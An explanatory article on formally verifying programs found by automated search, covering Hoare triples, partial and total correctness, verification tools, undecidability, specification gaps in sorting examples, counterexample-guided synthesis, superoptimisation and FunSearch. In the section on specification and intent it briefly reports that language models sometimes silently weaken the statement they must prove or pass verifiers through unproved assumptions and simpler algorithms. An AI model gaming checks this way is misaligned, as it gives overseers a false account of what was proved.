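# Formal verification of programs found by automated search, and why it needs precise specifications

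## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a computer program meets its specification. The specification states in a formal language what the program must do. The proof covers every input the specification allows, including inputs nobody thought to try. Specialists have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic software this way, usually with a great deal of labour.

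Formal verification has gained a new use because computers now find programs by automated search. Some search software enumerates candidate programs, some evolves them by mutation and selection, and some has a language model write a program and repair it until it works. The resulting program may have no human author who can explain it. A machine-checked proof gives people a reason to rely on the program regardless of where it came from or whether anyone has read it.

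### Tests and proofs

Most programmers gain confidence in a program by testing it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. A passed test shows only that the program works on that input, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine that tested a billion pairs every second would need about 585 years to finish.

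In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test every input to a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, it would have taken more than 10,000 years. In its working life, the circuit would therefore perform only a negligible fraction of the multiplications its users expected it to get right. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he proposed studying a mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. One can then argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well.

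Hillel Wayne points out an exception to Dijkstra's remark in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. When the set of possible inputs is small enough, testing all of them is a proof. A function of a single 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion inputs, which an ordinary computer can test in seconds or minutes. Adding a second 32-bit argument makes testing every input impractical.

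### Specification, program and proof

A verified program comes with a specification and a proof, and a small example can show all three. The absolute value of a number is the number without its sign, so 5 and −5 both have the absolute value 5. In the program below, := means "set to".

```
precondition:   x is an integer
program:        if x < 0 then y := −x else y := x
postcondition:  y ≥ 0 and (y = x or y = −x)
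```

The precondition is what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition is what the specification requires of the result. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Tony Hoare introduced a notation that combines them with the program in one statement, now written {P} S {Q} and called a Hoare triple. It means that if the precondition P holds before the program S starts, the postcondition Q holds when S finishes. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers write definite assertions about their routines, each of which a checker could verify separately. Robert Floyd turned this into a fully formal method for programs drawn as flowcharts in 1967, and Hoare adapted it to ordinary program text.

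A triple is a claim that needs a proof. For the absolute value, two rules are enough to prove it for infinitely many inputs. To prove something about an if-statement, one proves it for each branch, assuming the condition that leads there. To prove something about an assignment such as y := −x, one replaces y with −x in the postcondition and shows that the resulting statement held before the assignment. In the branch where x < 0, this gives "−x ≥ 0 and (−x = x or −x = −x)". The first half follows from x < 0, and the second half holds because −x = −x. In the other branch, the substitution gives "x ≥ 0 and (x = x or x = −x)", which holds because x ≥ 0 is the branch condition and x = x.

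They also rest on the assumption that −x is positive whenever x is negative. In the usual 32-bit format this fails only for the lowest value, −2,147,483,648, because the highest value is 2,147,483,647. Java's standard absolute-value function returns the lowest value unchanged, which OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a change request for the Java libraries, calls surprising but true. There are two accurate ways to specify the function for such integers. The precondition can be narrowed to x > −2,147,483,648, which makes callers responsible for keeping the lowest value out, or the specification can require the program to stop with an error on that value, as the new Java function does. Hoare described the general problem in 1969, when he listed three conventions for numbers that outgrow their range and warned that a proof resting on one of them holds only for machines that follow it.

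### Programs that never finish

Hoare's own worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. All its numbers are non-negative integers, r ends up as the remainder and q as the quotient:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

With x = 7 and y = 2, r falls from 7 to 5, 3 and 1 while q counts up to 3, and 7 = 1 + 2 × 3. Hoare proved, without any precondition, that if the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The invariant here is x = r + y × q.

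The theorem is true, and yet the program fails when y is 0. Subtracting 0 leaves r as it was, and the loop runs forever. The triple survives because it promises something only about runs that finish. Apt and Olderog state the distinction exactly:

- A program is *partially correct* if every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition, and terminates, ends in a state satisfying the postcondition.
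- A program is *totally correct* if every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition terminates, and ends in a state satisfying the postcondition.

For the division program, total correctness needs the precondition y > 0 and a further argument that the loop stops. It stops because each pass makes r smaller and r cannot fall below zero.

Hoare knew that his rules gave no way to prove termination. Besides looping forever, a real program can fail to finish because it runs out of storage, time or number range. For these other failures, he thought it was probably better to prove correctness only on the condition that the program finishes, and let the machine give a warning when it doesn't. Leaving termination unproved matters more when programs are found by search. A program that loops forever on every input is partially correct for every specification, and it is short enough that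 a search for partial correctness alone could find it early. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, guards against this by also proving termination, except for loops that the programmer has specially marked.

### Three families of tools

Proofs about real programs can run to many thousands of lines, so people rely on software to construct and check them. These tools differ mainly in how much of the proof they find automatically.

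In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or another program writes the proof in a formal language, and a small component called the kernel accepts or rejects it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, dates the first such system, Automath, to 1967. Proof assistants can handle very demanding specifications, but somebody has to supply the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann writes in *Prediction* (2025) that seL4, an operating system kernel verified in Isabelle by 2009, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

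Automated verifiers take over much of this work. In Dafny, or in Verus, a verifier for Rust, the programmer writes the precondition and postcondition next to the code. The tool turns both into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The solver looks for a case in which the precondition holds and the postcondition fails. If it establishes that no such case exists, the proof is complete. Any such case it finds is a counterexample; for an absolute-value function on 32-bit integers whose precondition does not exclude it, this would be −2,147,483,648. Sometimes the solver gets no result either way. A Dafny user who sees an error message therefore has to work out whether the code is wrong or the tool could not find the proof, which can be difficult, according to the Dafny guide.

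Model checkers do not need a written proof. They use an algorithm to examine the possible behaviours of a system with finitely many states, or of a simplified description that has finitely many. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis founded the technique in 1981, and their *Turing Lecture* describes it as a way to determine whether an abstract model of a design satisfies a formula of temporal logic. Such formulas make statements about the order of events, for example that every request eventually receives an answer. When the formula fails, the model checker produces a run of the system that leads to the fault. Large systems are difficult to check because the numbers of states of their parts multiply. Thirty switches with two positions each already have more than a billion joint settings. Clarke, in *Model Checking*, called his work on this "state explosion" a 27-year quest.

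An automated searcher's success depends heavily on the choice of tool. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) specified 77 textbook algorithms with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean, then asked language models to write both program and proof, with repeated chances to repair them after error messages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fully succeeded on 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, with fewer repair rounds, reached 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in each of the other two. Stronger language models have since appeared, so these success rates are out of date, and the gap between the tools is more informative. Verus and Dafny both rely on a solver, but Verus was much harder for the language models. In Verus they also had to follow Rust's strict rules about memory, and they often failed to write code that Verus could parse.

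### Why finding is hard and checking is easy

No verification tool can settle every case. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers what a program does, not features of its text such as whether it contains an if-statement. Computing the absolute value is such a property, and so is meeting almost any other specification worth writing.

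No perfect verifier can decide for every program whether it is a totally correct implementation of the absolute value, because such a verifier could solve the halting problem. This is the question of whether a given program ever finishes on a given input, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers it for all programs. Given any program A and input i, we can build a program T that, on input x, runs A on i, discards the outcome, and returns the absolute value of x. T is correct if A finishes on i, but incorrect if A runs forever, since T then never returns anything. The verifier could therefore determine whether A finishes on i by checking whether T is correct.

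Partial correctness is undecidable too. Suppose T runs A and then returns −1, which is a wrong answer. T is then partially correct exactly when A runs forever, because it returns the wrong answer only if A halts. A verifier that could always decide partial correctness would therefore again solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that gives a correct yes or no for every program and every specification. It still allows tools that sometimes return no answer, tools limited to finite systems, and tools that require more than the program itself, such as annotations or a complete proof.

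Checking a complete formal proof is routine. The proof is a finite list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. Hoare's proof for the division program has twelve lines. As Hoare observed, his axiom for assignments describes a pattern of symbols, and it is easy to see whether a given piece of text fits the pattern. A checker makes such comparisons line by line, which requires no understanding of why the program works. It also examines only one proof, whereas someone searching for a proof faces an unlimited number of candidates and may be looking for one that does not exist.

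Verified program search relies on this difference to divide the work between a searcher, which proposes a program together with a proof, and a checker, which accepts or rejects the pair. The searcher can be wrong most of the time. Its mistakes waste time and computation, but they cannot get a false proof accepted as long as the checker is sound. Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best applications of language models because the checker rejects whatever the model makes up and the model has to try again.

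*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a February 2026 attempt to have Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 prove the correctness of one translation step in CertiRocq, a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. The model followed the pattern of an existing proof for a related step. It wrote pieces of proof, ran them through Rocq, read the error messages and revised, sometimes for hours without supervision. After about four days it had a complete proof of some 7,800 lines. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. The researcher wrote none of the new proof, but a few times the model got stuck and the researcher had to explain the underlying reasoning in ordinary English.

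### Specification and intent

The checker compares the program with the specification. It has no access to the intent, which is what people need from the program, whether or not they have written it down.

The Dafny guide illustrates the gap with the absolute value. Suppose the postcondition is only y ≥ 0. Dafny accepts both the ordinary program and one that returns 0 for every input, and both proofs are valid. Requiring also that y = x whenever x ≥ 0 excludes the constant program but still allows any non-negative output for a negative input, such as 7 for −5. Adding the requirement that y = −x whenever x < 0 makes the absolute value the only function that meets the specification. A programmer trying to compute absolute values would be unlikely to write the constant program, but a search guided only by the first postcondition could return it, because it meets that postcondition as well as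 the ordinary program does.

A postcondition can determine every result and still leave out properties that matter, such as speed. Zhao and colleagues note that bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy the usual specification of sorting, although bubble sort is far slower on long lists. They therefore had a language model check whether each verified program used the algorithm they had asked for. In Dafny, 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions passed the verifier, and 40.3% passed both the verifier and this check. Some of the solutions that passed only the verifier had avoided the proof through features such as unproved assumptions, and others implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested. There is a further risk when the searcher can edit the specification, because language models sometimes silently weaken the statement they have to prove, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves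 Machine-Checked Proofs*. Somebody has to prevent the searcher from changing the specification, or at least compare it with the original before relying on the result.

In 1969, Hoare wrote that his techniques could prove a program correct if its user's intentions could be described rigorously as assertions about the values of variables. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) added that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself, and said his basic mistake had been to set up proof in opposition to testing. A test can catch what a proof misses here. The constant program fails a test that expects −5 to give 5, because the tester takes that expectation from the intended behavior rather than from the formal postcondition.

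As proofs become easier to produce, Kleppmann expects the hard part to become writing the specification and knowing whether the properties proved are the ones people cared about. He sees this as progress because writing a specification takes expertise and careful thought but far less work than writing a proof by hand.

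## Writing the specification

To get a verified program, someone has to express an intent as a formula, and a request in ordinary language often fits several formulas. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. Language models typically write a program for the first meaning. Lahiri's postcondition for the second requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. This excludes 2 from the result but still allows [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4], because it doesn't restrict the order of the result or how often a number appears in it.

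Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, counts requirements engineering, the work of finding out what people need from a system, among the hardest parts of software engineering. Programmers have long worked from incomplete and slightly wrong requirements and used common sense to fill the gaps. Meyer warns that such requirements may no longer be good enough when a machine generates the code, because correctly generated code will follow the requirements even where they are wrong.

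Asking the user can sometimes recover the missing detail. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user possible tests and asks which are right. In one example, the request is to find the shared elements of two lists. A user who rejects [2,2] as the answer for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] establishes that the result should not contain repeats. In a small study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

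### Three specifications of sorting

Sorting shows how much a formula can miss even when everyone knows what the result should look like. Suppose a program takes a list of integers and returns a list. Here are three possible postconditions:

```
A:  output[i] ≤ output[j] for all positions i < j
B:  A, and a value occurs in the output exactly when it occurs in the input
C:  A, and every value occurs equally often in the output and in the input
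```

Take the input [1,0,1]. There are 27 lists of length three over the values 0, 1 and 2, and the specifications allow these:

| Specification | Allowed outputs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A | [0,0,0], [0,0,1], [0,0,2], [0,1,1], [0,1,2], [0,2,2], [1,1,1], [1,1,2], [1,2,2], [2,2,2] | 10 of 27 |
| B | [0,0,1], [0,1,1] | 2 of 27 |
| C | [0,1,1] | 1 of 27 |

The input does not appear in specification A, so a program can meet the specification by always returning [0,0,0]. It could also always return the empty list, which is sorted because it has no two positions to compare.

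It is easy to leave a necessary requirement out of a specification. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, uses sorting to illustrate property-based testing, in which software generates many inputs and checks a general rule on each. Its sample test checks only that each element is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned the empty list would pass. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* reprints the same test. Lahiri describes a similar gap in a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both inputs, without repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. An automated check exposed the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether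 the specification rejected them.

Specification B requires the output to contain the same distinct values as the input, but it doesn't specify how many times each value must occur. A program that deletes repeats meets B on every input, so if two people earn the same salary, a sorted list of salaries would show it only once. *Decision Procedures for Sequence Theories (Technical Report)* (2023) presents a verification of quicksort that proves only the requirement B adds to A, that sorting leaves the set of elements unchanged. The report calls this a weaker form of the requirement that the output be a permutation (a rearrangement) of the input. Even this weaker form is known to be difficult for verification tools.

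Specification C requires a permutation, and for integers, any two programs that meet it return the same list for every input. The smallest value in the input must also occur in the output, and nothing larger can stand before it, so it comes first. The same argument applies to each remaining element in turn. Textbooks use this specification. The University of Maryland's *Sorting* states it in Dafny by counting each value, and Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* states it in Rocq as "sorted and a permutation". Order and permutation need separate proofs. In the competition described in *VerifyThis 2019* (2020), participants had to prove them as separate tasks, and the existing verified version of the algorithm that the organisers knew of proved only order.

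There are also several ways to write "in order". One can compare every pair of positions, as in A above, or only neighbours, as Software Foundations does in its main definition. The two are equivalent, but comparing neighbours makes the proofs much easier, partly because the formula needs no position numbers or rule for positions beyond the end of the list. Course material at Princeton University recommends writing a specification in two ways and proving the two versions equivalent. This can build confidence, but no proof can establish that a formula matches an informal requirement.

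Some sorting programs rearrange an array in place instead of returning a new one. For these programs, *Loop invariants* (2012) gives a postcondition that compares the array `a` with `old a`, its contents before the sort. Without `old`, this part of the postcondition would compare the array with itself, so every program would satisfy it.

### What specification C leaves open

C allows only one result for integers, because equal integers are interchangeable, but it can allow several for records. Suppose a program sorts the records (1, Ann), (0, Bob) and (1, Cem) by number. C allows both the order Bob, Ann, Cem and the order Bob, Cem, Ann. A sort is *stable* if it keeps records with equal keys in their original order, as in the first of these results. People rely on stability when they sort messages by date and then by sender, and expect each sender's messages to stay in date order.

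*A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) proves the permutation property and stability as separate theorems. One of its formulas says, roughly, that sorting does not disturb any selection of elements that is already in order:

```
if filter(p, input) is in order,
then filter(p, sort(input)) = filter(p, input)
```

Here `filter(p, ...)` keeps the elements that satisfy a condition p. If p is "the number is 1", it keeps Ann and Cem. They are already in order because their numbers are equal, so Ann must still come before Cem after the sort.

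C also sets no limit on running time, so bubble sort meets it as well as merge sort does. A program that tries every rearrangement of the list until it finds one in order also meets C, even though a list of 20 different numbers has 2.4 billion billion rearrangements. A proof of total correctness would show that this program eventually finishes, but not how soon. To exclude it, the specification needs an explicit bound, for example on the number of comparisons, and the proof must show that the program stays within that bound.

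Memory use needs a separate bound. *Software Foundations* calculates how many list nodes an insertion creates but does not prove the figure. Memory limits can matter in practice. According to kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers*, a 156-byte ZIP file could crash lean-zip, a compression library with a verified core, if the file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. The library's proofs did not cover the code that reads this size.

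Finally, C restricts only the returned list. A program that sorts correctly still meets C if it also sends the list to a stranger or overwrites another variable. Dafny reduces the risk of unwanted overwriting by making each method declare which existing objects it may change. Ruling out unwanted network traffic requires a specification that describes the network.

### Choosing what to prove

Closing all these gaps takes work, and people often need only some of a program's behavior to be right. They can choose among several kinds of property, which differ in how hard they are to state and how much they rule out.

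The absence of crashes is the easiest property to specify because it requires hardly any knowledge of what the program is for. The same rules against reading outside the program's memory or dividing by zero apply to a sorting program and a video player. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Some of the proofs show that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. These proofs are valuable because attackers often use memory errors to break into systems. But a program that never crashes can still be wrong, such as a sorting program that always returns the empty list.

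Another option is to write a slow, simple program as a reference and require the new program to return the same result on every input. For example, insertion sort could be the reference for a faster merge sort. This suits automated search well because people can read and run the reference, and the search can look for speed without being able to change the results. However, every mistake or arbitrary choice in the reference becomes a requirement. If the reference happens to reverse two records with equal keys, a stable sort fails because it keeps them in their original order.

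A full description of behavior specifies what the result must be without giving a procedure for computing it. C is such a description for integers. Users of a program verified against a full description can rely on that description without reading the code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, a Google DeepMind team verified the Signal messenger's compiled cryptographic code in this way. AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics behind the protocol and 5.3 million more to connect it to the machine instructions. Cryptography has precise mathematical definitions to start from, but a complete specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program itself, as Imperial College London points out.

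Servers and blockchains are supposed to keep running, so their specifications describe what happens while they run. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens. For example, Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* proves for one blockchain that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when it runs. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every valid transaction going through. A finite run can show that a safety property is broken, but it can't refute a liveness property, because the good event might still happen later.

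Systems usually need both safety and liveness properties. A blockchain that rejects every transaction satisfies the fee rule, so safety alone is not enough. Liveness alone is also weak, because it allows a transaction to take a thousand years as long as it eventually goes through. Adding a ten-second deadline removes this loophole and turns the requirement into a safety property, since a violation can be detected once ten seconds have passed. Total correctness also combines the two kinds, with partial correctness as the safety property and termination as the liveness property.

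Even a small component can call for a choice among several such properties. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, use the example of a queue that several parts of a program access at the same time. One could prove any of the following:

- memory safety: no operation reads or writes memory it should not touch;
- first-in, first-out order: items leave in the order in which they arrived;
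- linearizability: each operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end;
- lock freedom: some operation always makes progress, even if other parts of the program stall.

The first three properties do not guarantee that any item ever leaves the queue, and lock freedom does not guarantee that the correct item leaves. Whoever writes the specification must also decide whether the queue can run out of memory and which steps other parts of the program can interrupt. Specifying large systems raises further problems because some requirements span many components.

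Some requirements compare several runs of a program. Computer scientists call them *hyperproperties*, and secrecy is the standard example. Let out(p, s) be everything an outsider can observe when a program runs with public input p and secret s. Secrecy then requires:

```
out(p, s1) = out(p, s2)   for every p, s1 and s2
```

A single run can't violate this formula, because a leak is a difference between runs with different secrets. The formula is too strict for a password checker, which has to reveal whether the guess p matches the password s. Its output must differ between a password that matches and one that doesn't, so the specification should require equal outputs only when the guess matches both passwords or neither.

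The definition of "observe" matters just as much. Suppose the checker compares the guess with the password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who can measure the running time precisely can then find the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 208 guesses, although there are about 209 billion possible passwords. The formula excludes this leak only if out(p, s) includes the running time.

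### Specifications that demand too much

The plain secrecy formula is an example of over-specification because it rules out acceptable programs. A simpler example comes from sorting. If somebody writes < instead of ≤ in specification C, the input [1,0,1] has no allowed output, because two 1s can't be in strictly increasing order. No program can then meet the specification, so a search for one runs until it times out. Requiring a stable sort when nobody needs one is a less drastic mistake, but it can still exclude the fastest program.

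Rules inferred from a program's name or documentation can also be too strong. Maaz and colleagues built an AI agent that read Python libraries, proposed properties that should hold and tested them. Some of these tests found real bugs, such as NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returning negative samples from a distribution that has only positive values. The agent also tested the reasonable rule that Easter falls on a Sunday, and reported that a function for computing the date of Easter returned other days for some years. The function's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calculation used the Julian calendar.

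An excessive precondition is more dangerous than an excessive postcondition, which usually attracts attention because the proof fails, whereas an excessive precondition makes the proof easier. For example, adding the precondition that the input has no repeated values to the strict version of C would let the proof succeed, but the program would be useless to anyone whose lists contain repeats. The sorting specification in *Loop invariants* requires a non-empty array whose positions start at 1. The paper describes this as an easily dropped simplification that keeps its explanations short. In many programming languages positions start at 0, and real programs often sort empty lists, so a library that kept this precondition would guarantee nothing to many of its callers.

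Meyer introduced *design by contract*, in which a precondition is an obligation on the caller and a postcondition is a guarantee to the caller. *VibeContract* (2026) applies this approach to AI-written code. If the calling code is also verified, the verifier checks that it satisfies the precondition at every call. An unverified caller can violate the precondition unnoticed, and the proof then guarantees nothing about the result. Checking preconditions at runtime exposes such violations but may stop the program. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program meets the specification and the proof is vacuous.

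These ideas give an exact way to compare two specifications. Let P₀ and Q₀ be the precondition and postcondition of a reference specification, and P and Q those of a new one. The new specification can safely replace the reference if two implications hold:

```
P₀ ⇒ P    every input the reference allows is still allowed
Q  ⇒ Q₀   every result the new specification allows also satisfies the reference
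```

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, used these implications and their converses to assess specifications that language models had written in Verus. They examined 13,716 files for 762 tasks, each file containing a program, a specification and a proof. Of the files Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks, which looked for vacuous specifications, tested each specification on sample inputs and outputs, and compared it with a reference. One task was to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated specification required the right length but did not require the result to come from the collection, so for the collection containing [1,2] and [3], it allowed [9].

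Most of the specifications flagged in the comparison seemed stronger than the reference. For 84.1% of those flagged, Verus failed to prove that the generated specification was equivalent to the reference or weaker. The language models may have demanded too much, but a failed proof attempt does not establish a real difference, and the reference could be at fault. The researchers reviewed 61 reference specifications that their screening had singled out and found likely defects in 36. In one case, adding a missing guarantee to the reference made 10 of 11 failing specifications equivalent to it.

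### Finding the rules of existing code

Much existing software has no written specification, so people have to work out its rules from the code and how it is used. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues called this a major obstacle to finding errors in real systems. They inferred programmers' beliefs from source code and looked for contradictions. For example, if a program uses a pointer and later checks whether it is null, one of the two steps is probably wrong.

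A logic bug occurs when software violates one of the implicit rules about how it should work. Logic bugs rarely cause crashes or other failures that automated tools can detect, so a proof that a program never crashes would not rule them out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) tested how well language models can infer these implicit rules.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the experiment, which used 21 known bugs: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code. The model had three attempts per bug, with up to 1,000 test inputs in each. An attempt succeeded if any input made the faulty and repaired programs return different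 results. The researchers told the model which rule the bug violated in the informed setting, but it had to infer the rule from the code in the blind setting.

| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

The informal proofs were arguments about correctness that no proof checker verified. Fuzzing and symbolic execution, both more traditional methods, did much worse. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, found no bugs in the blind setting and one in the informed setting. Symbolic execution, which uses a solver to look for inputs that lead down particular paths through the code, also found none in the blind setting. In the informed setting, the language model found 13 bugs while reading the code for symbolic execution, but the execution engine confirmed only two.

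The increase from 8 to 21 suggests that the main difficulty was knowing the rule. But a supplied rule also hints at where to look. Someone told how a database should order missing values, for instance, will start with the code that compares values and can ignore most of the rest. The comparison between the two settings can't separate this help from the benefit of knowing what counts as a violation. A further test could separate them by giving the language model a long list of the program's rules, most of them unbroken, and counting how many bugs it still finds.

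The models may also have found some of the bugs by remembering them. Without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Nine of the bugs were unfamiliar to every model tested. In blind code review, Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of these nine and 15 of all 21, so memory does not explain all of its success. The experiments also turned up 316 bugs outside the original set, of which 189 were already fixed or known to the maintainers.

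Another risk of inferring a specification from code is that, if the code is wrong, the specification may describe the bug. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines this by having language models write specifications for faulty programs. A correct specification exposes the fault by making verification fail. The verifier accepts the faulty program if the specification is what the paper calls "weak" (too loose to expose the fault) or "misled" (it follows the faulty program). The paper's proposed method, RULER, therefore has the language model work out the expected precondition and postcondition from the written requirement alone before it uses the code.

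## Searching for a program that meets the specification

Even short programs are too numerous to try one by one. With 100 possible instructions, there are 10^20 programs of ten instructions, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. An automated search therefore has to use its failed candidates to choose better ones, and how well it does so depends on the feedback it gets. Some checkers only accept or reject a program, while others return an input on which it fails, a score, or an error message that describes the missing part of the proof.

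### Counterexample-guided synthesis

In 2006, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. With their tool, Sketch, a programmer could leave holes in a program and have the computer fill them. The task has this logical form:

```
find a program P such that
for every allowed input x, the result P(x) meets the specification
```

Finding a program and checking it on every input at once is hard for solvers, so the method alternates between two easier tasks. A searcher finds a program that works correctly on a short list of test inputs. A checker then looks for any allowed input on which this program fails. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and the searcher tries again. If none exists, the program meets the specification.

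Suppose the program should take an 8-bit number and return only its lowest set bit, which means keeping the rightmost 1 and changing every other 1 to 0. For 12, or 00001100 in binary, the result is 00000100, or 4. As a specification:

```
bit i of the result is 1 exactly when
bit i of x is 1 and every bit to its right is 0
```

The searcher may combine x, constants, the minus sign and AND, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever both have a 1. Starting with the single test x = 1, the search could go like this:

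| Tests | Candidate | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | fails at 3: returns 3 instead of 1 |
| 1, 3 | x AND 1 | fails at 2: returns 0 instead of 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | x AND −x | correct for all 256 inputs |

The last candidate works because of how computers store negative numbers. To get −x, they flip every bit of x and add 1. For 12, flipping gives 11110011 and adding 1 gives 11110100. The addition restores the lowest 1 and the zeros after it, while all the bits further left stay flipped. ANDing x with −x therefore keeps only the lowest 1. The checker can try all 256 inputs for 8-bit numbers, but it would need an SMT solver for 64-bit numbers.

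A counterexample usually rules out many candidates besides the one that produced it. For example, the program that always returns 1 also passes tests 1 and 3, and test 2 rules it out. Each counterexample is a new input, because the candidate was correct on all the inputs already in the list. The search above could therefore never need more than 255 counterexamples, and it needed two.

The method can also show that no candidate meets the specification. Without the minus sign, every candidate is either a constant or x AND c, where c is a constant. Testing the inputs 2 and 3 rules out all of them. No constant works because the two inputs need different results. No program of the form x AND c works because the second bit of c from the right would have to be 1 for input 2 and 0 for input 3. A person would then have to allow more operations.

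The number of candidate programs grows quickly with program length. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this growth confined the method to small individual functions.

### Superoptimisation

Compilers translate programs into machine instructions and speed them up with fixed rules, which often miss the fastest version. A superoptimiser searches for a faster sequence of instructions that does the same thing. The original code serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. Alexia Massalin's superoptimiser of 1987 tried instruction sequences from shortest to longest, which is feasible only for very short ones.

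STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken presented in 2013, makes random changes to a program instead. Each change replaces an instruction, alters what an instruction operates on, swaps two instructions or deletes one. STOKE then runs the new version on test inputs and calculates a score, which rises with the number of wrong output bits and with the estimated running time. It always accepts a change that doesn't raise the score. If a change raises the score by d, STOKE accepts it with probability e^(−βd), where β is a constant that sets how strict the search is. With β = 1, it would accept an increase of 1 about 37% of the time and an increase of 5 less than 1%.

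Accepting worse versions is useful because a single change to a working program usually breaks it, so the search must often go through incorrect programs to reach a very different and faster correct one. STOKE therefore runs a solver only on candidates that pass all the tests. The solver tries to prove that the candidate and the original always produce the same outputs. If it finds an input on which they differ, STOKE adds that input to the tests, as in counterexample-guided synthesis.

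The code STOKE found for Montgomery multiplication, a calculation used in public-key cryptography, ran 1.6 times as fast as the code the GCC compiler produced at a high optimisation setting. The 2013 version of STOKE handled only code without loops.

When an existing program serves as the specification, its mistakes become requirements, so a faster version of Java's absolute-value function would still have to return −2,147,483,648 when given −2,147,483,648. Somebody also has to decide which registers and memory locations count as outputs. If the list leaves out a register that later code reads, the replacement can be proved equivalent to the original and still break the larger program.

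### Evolution guided by a score

Evolutionary search keeps a collection of programs, varies the best ones and adds the results to the collection. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, a language model makes the variations. The model receives a few high-scoring programs and an instruction to write a better one. An evaluator runs each new program and scores it, and the score usually takes the place of a specification. What the evaluator checks determines whether the outcome is proved or only tested.

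FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In this case, a cap set is a set of points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no three points on a line. Three different points lie on a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all equal or all different. The goal is to find a large cap set. The language model wrote a function that ranks all 6,561 possible points, and a fixed routine added them in that order, leaving out any point that would complete a line. The best program produced a cap set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

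This result is proved. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so it is enough to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, that the third point is not in the set. The proof covers only this set and doesn't show that the program would find large cap sets in other dimensions. FunSearch also found rules for packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. These rules beat standard ones on sample problems, but those tests don't prove that they always do better.

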